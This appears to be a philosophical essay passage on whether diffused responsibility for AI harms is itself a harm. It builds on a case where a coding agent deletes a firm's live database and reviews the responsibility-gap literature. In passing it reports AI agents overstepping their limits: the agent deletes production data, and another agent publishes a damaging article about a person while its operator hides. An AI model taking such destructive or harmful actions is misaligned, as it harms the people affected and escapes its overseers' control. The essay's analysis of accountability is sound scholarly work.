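Suppose the clinics lose the same data and receive the same compensation in two versions of the case. In the first, the host and the seller of the coding assistant hand over their logs, and the owner of the dental-software firm apologises and tells the clinics that she had switched off approvals. In the second, the insurer pays and every company says the cause lay elsewhere. Many people would think the second version is worse for the clinics. Since the loss and the payment are the same in both, this intuition supports the view that diffused responsibility is itself a harm.

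In the second version, the host has probably learned nothing, and its next customer may lose data too. To remove that difference, suppose that all the companies close the next day and that nobody else could learn from an explanation. If the silence still seems worse, the multiplier reading cannot explain why. The remaining difference is that the clinics put a fair question to people who could have answered it, and those people evaded it. The review article *Responsibility Gaps* mentions that compensation, apologies and explanations are hard to obtain when nobody is accountable for a harm. Insurance solves only the problem of compensation.

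If lightning had destroyed the data after everyone had taken proper care, no one would be to blame, and a notice and a payment would seem to be enough. So the clinics are wronged when someone owes them an answer and withholds it, and the lack of a culprit does not in itself wrong them. This makes the harm reading narrower than it first appears, because the number of contributors doesn't matter. If all five parties gave the clinics a full account, responsibility would be spread as widely as before, but nobody would have a complaint about silence.

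A sceptic can reply that explanations matter only for their uses, such as choosing a safer supplier or deciding whether to sue, and that our intuitions still respond to those uses even when a thought experiment rules them out. The test also doesn't show how large the harm is, and a clinic missing five weeks of bookings would probably rather have its data back than an apology.

### The same duties, with and without a fault

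For the second test, suppose the companies had agreed on their duties beforehand. The host must confirm the deletion of any database in use, the seller must require approval for deletions, the AI company must test its model on databases with unclear names, and the dental-software firm must keep a daily copy elsewhere. All of them must keep logs. Whoever is at fault, the firm must explain any loss to the clinics within a month and compensate them.

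If the host then leaves out its confirmation step and the agent deletes the live database, the clinics know whom to ask and the firm knows whom to pursue. Just as many companies are involved as before, but their responsibility is not diffuse, which supports the view that diffused responsibility is a gap in governance.

Carelessness is one problem that could remain even when every duty has an owner, because each owner relies on the others. The programmer may approve a deletion by reflex because the host will ask again, while the host's engineers may neglect their own check because customers now have to approve deletions. Assigning duties removes the excuse for carelessness more reliably than the temptation, so the multiplier reading passes the test.

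The other case is an accident in which everyone did their duty. Suppose a former contractor had mislabelled the live database as a test copy, and the programmer checked the label and approved the command. The clinics were closed for a holiday, so the host saw no traffic, and the daily copy had a fault that no reasonable check would have found. The firm explains and pays, as agreed, but nobody deserves blame. Some people find this unsatisfactory because they think victims are deprived of something when there is no one to blame, even if they get an explanation. Others will see the accident as bad luck, like the lightning.

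### Counting the deletion and the diffusion

A taxonomy that lists both the deletion and the diffusion of responsibility as harms can count the same loss twice. In the earlier example, leaving out the host's confirmation step raised the expected loss from $10,000 to $110,000. An auditor who lists the deletion as a risk values it at $110,000. If she also lists "diffused responsibility" and values it by the extra losses it causes, she adds $100,000 that the $110,000 already includes.

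| Entry | Without the step | With the step | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | $110,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Diffused responsibility | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Total on the list | $210,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 |

The true expected loss without the step is $110,000, because the first entry already includes the second. The list also doubles the apparent benefit of the step, which could lead a company to choose it over a control that saves more.

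Incident counts can go wrong in the same way. If a database of AI incidents files the PocketOS deletion under both data loss and accountability failure, it counts the event twice. Almost every harm from a chain of companies involves several parties, so the accountability category would grow whenever any other category did, and readers would learn little from its size.

A separate entry is justified when it records something that the first entry leaves out. In the matplotlib case, the article about Scott Shambaugh was one harm. Another was that for days he could find no person to withdraw or explain it, which would have been a harm even if the article had not damaged his reputation. An auditor could record such cases by asking whether the people affected put a question to someone who owed them an answer, and whether they got one.

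Leaving diffusion out altogether would also be misleading, because a firm that has assigned no duties would look as safe as a well-run one if its agent had not yet deleted the wrong database. A better list would treat diffusion as a factor that raises the other risks, include separate checks for missing duties and records, and count a missing answer as a harm only if somebody owed it.

### Autonomy or the number of hands

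An accident in which everyone did their duty resembles the cases philosophers call responsibility gaps. Most of their arguments concern machine autonomy, whereas diffusion concerns the number of people involved.

Matthias based his argument only on autonomy, describing how programmers lose control in stages. A programmer who writes every line can inspect and correct the program. A neural network stores what it has learned in a form that nobody can read directly, a system that learns in use changes after its makers have tested it, and an autonomous agent may act where its maker cannot see it. None of these stages requires more people, so one programmer working alone could produce the responsibility gap. Merging all five parties in the database case into one company would not close it.

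Matthias accepted that some accidents are nobody's fault. In one of his examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance. He worried that learning machines would make such cases common while people became unable to do without the machines.

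His argument is weaker for many present agents, because the underlying model usually stays fixed between releases. Agents that rewrite their own instructions or memory are closer to what he had in mind. He also dismissed statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But blame does not require a guarantee. By Thompson's standard for officials, it is enough that the owner should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable.

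Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, bring in the number of hands. They divide the problem into four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame, because each person has a legitimate excuse.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their own actions to one another, like a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that an AI system produced.
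- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, for instance because it relies on a private company's system.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who design or use a system do not see, or are not able or motivated to meet, their duty to prevent harm.

Matthias described only the responsibility gap that comes from machine autonomy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that bureaucracies and corporations produced another gap, in which many parties contribute to one outcome, long before machines could learn. Their example is a crash involving a partly automated car. The driver, the manufacturer, two software suppliers, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, manage traffic and license drivers may all have contributed. Autonomy makes the crash harder to foresee, and the number of parties makes it easier for each to have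 an excuse.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's reasons for caring about culpability gaps fit more than one of the readings. People who can escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm, which fits the reading of diffused responsibility as a multiplier of other harms. Victims are also less likely to receive compensation, and people lose a legitimate target for their resentment, which is closer to a harm in itself. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also reject "solutionism", the belief that new technical tools or legal rules are enough. To answer that criticism, someone who holds the governance-gap reading would have to show that people take up the duties a rule assigns to them.

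Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies into those that doubt such gaps exist, those that accept them without much concern, and those that find them worrying. Daniel Tigard, one of the doubters, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new kinds of machine. He rejects the assumption that technology creates a gap, which is shared by pessimists, who want to hold back the technology, and optimists, who want to bridge the gap. He could be right about this and the clinics could still face several companies that each blamed the others.

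Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) also deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators deserve indirect blame. They think the real problem is a "control gap", which arises when a machine has less control over its own behaviour than acceptable safety requires. Their argument is also about autonomy, and they don't say how to divide the blame among the people they list. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", which separate problems of knowledge from problems of control. The clinics' difficulty looks mostly like a problem of knowledge, because the evidence is split between companies' logs.

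Peter Königs (2022), also writing about autonomous systems, asks defenders of responsibility gaps to say more clearly when such gaps occur and why they matter. The second question also applies to the view that diffused responsibility is a harm. The comparison with lightning gives part of the answer, since having no one to blame is tolerable when no one is trying to avoid blame.

In 2016 John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for what a robot did but can find nobody who deserves it, and he warned that they might blame a scapegoat. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) he argues that some gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option breaks a moral duty, such as deciding which of two patients gets the only ventilator. Delegating such a choice to a machine can spare them part of the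 burden. Both arguments depend on the machine's autonomy, and neither gives a reason to welcome diffusion in the database case, where several people left out a safeguard and nobody faced a tragic choice.

Most of this dispute could therefore be resolved either way without settling who owes the clinics an answer. Chan and colleagues help to keep the two questions apart by arguing that calling a system an agent does not shift responsibility onto it. They use the word "agency" deliberately, because they think developers do not fully control what a trained system does, and they warn that people who rule out machine agency altogether may not notice when they are giving up their own. Their position concerns autonomy, but it leads back to the problem of many hands, because whatever responsibility stays with people still has to be divided among them.

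### Conditions that better procedure cannot repair

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some failures of accountability are built into how people, institutions and AI systems are arranged. It calls this "constitutive" unaccountability. In such cases, no available party can explain its conduct, submit to judgment and bear the consequences, so no amount of effort will produce accountability while the arrangement lasts.

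They derived their list of conditions in three stages. First, they searched an academic database for papers on AI or algorithms that used words such as "unaccountable". They kept 15 papers from the 472 results and the works that cited them or were cited by them, and sorted 315 passages by the condition each described. They then did the same with 248 passages from 27 interviews with AI professionals, recorded for a different project. Thirteen interviewees had technical jobs, seven were lawyers or legal scholars, and seven worked on the social side of AI. The result was 20 conditions in nine categories. Two conditions came only from the interviews. Some practitioners said, without giving a reason, that nobody could punish an AI system, and some had no contact with the standards meant to guide their work.

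Finally, they turned the conditions into questions and applied them to OpenClaw, the scaffold behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh. Using its documentation, a security analysis and Shambaugh's own account, they found 17 of the 20 conditions present. They were struck that the agent had a human-seeming identity on several sites while its operator stayed hidden for more than a week. Observers had nobody but the agent to blame, and Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took its side.

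Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that all 20 conditions are beyond repair. They place them along a scale:

| Position on the scale | What would restore accountability | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Practically achievable | Measures that already exist | Clear allocation of responsibility within a company |
| Theoretically achievable | New rules, liability or incentives, which some parties will resist | Penalties that outweigh the profit from neglecting accountability |
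| Conceptually unachievable | Nothing, because no candidate has the capacities that accountability requires | An AI system, which cannot experience punishment or remorse |

They write that, for the conditions in the last row, governance can only relocate accountability, for example by making people liable regardless of fault, or contain the problem by restricting where such systems operate.

The claim in *No One to Blame* about irreparable conditions is mainly about the machine as a bearer of responsibility. The paper puts diffusion within a company at the opposite end of its scale and most other conditions in the middle. For the many-hands problem, this scale supports the governance-gap reading more than the paper's title suggests.

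The score of 17 also needs careful interpretation. Three of the questions are whether the system is a legal person, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand and learn from consequences. By Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning, almost any current AI system would fail all three, including one with a careful, well-insured owner. They acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, which may have raised the score. Their passage counts show what scholars and practitioners discuss, not how often someone escapes answering for a harm.

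The phrase "regardless of effort" also depends partly on what counts as a change to the arrangement. If a website began to require verified owners for agents, someone in Shambaugh's position could find the operator at once. Nguyen and colleagues would count that as a change to the arrangement, so it would not refute them, but Shambaugh would see it as a better procedure that worked.

### Assigning responsibility by decision

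Nguyen and colleagues describe being accountable as a status that institutions confer, like being a company director. People who hold that responsibility can always be assigned by decision can use this premise in reply. If it is right, an institution can confer accountability on a human whenever an agent has a known owner, and the machine's lack of remorse does not matter, just as a lift's does not. What Nguyen and colleagues call relocating accountability would then be accountability itself, since someone has to explain, a forum can judge, and consequences follow. Strict liability already works this way for compensation.

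Philosophers have proposed moral versions of the same idea. Maximilian Kiener's *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could take responsibility for harm that AI causes simply by saying that they do. Nyholm, Lang and a colleague, writing about opaque AI in health care, propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. In the database case, however, each company would have a reason to wait for another to volunteer.

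In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group, who cannot check each one without losing the benefit of having an agent. She should instead set rules, values and conditions for referring messages to her beforehand, then inspect the results and revise the rules. If something goes wrong, she must answer for it whether or not she volunteers to, even without fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. By this standard, the owner of the dental-software firm must answer to the clinics even for the accident in which everyone did their duty. But the account covers the principal, so it gives the clinics less help with the host, which never directed the agent.

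A decision to assign responsibility can create duties to explain and to pay, but it cannot make a careful person deserve blame or give control to someone who lacks it. One of Nguyen and colleagues' conditions is "nominal responsibility", in which the person formally in charge has no authority to intervene. A rule that named the programmer as the responsible person would create another moral crumple zone.

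Assigning responsibility by decision also requires someone who can be held responsible. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, doubt that requiring every agent to have a responsible owner would be enough, because an owner may die while the agent keeps earning the money for its servers, or may hide behind anonymous companies. They propose treating some agents as legal persons whose funds or software a court could seize, much as maritime law lets a court seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. This is the most extreme form of assigning responsibility by decision, since it requires no human at all. But an agent like the one that attacked Shambaugh may own nothing worth taking, and seizing its software would not get him an explanation.

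Responsibility is even harder to assign in criminal law, because many crimes require a guilty mind. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an agent that pursues a lawful goal by hiring people through an online job site, each of whom does one innocent-looking part of a crime. The user did not ask for a crime, the workers do not know they are taking part in one, and the agent has no mind in the legal sense. Krook attributes the gap to both the loss of control that Matthias described and the number of participants, and he proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge. If a legislature adopted that rule, there would always be someone to convict, but that person might not deserve it.
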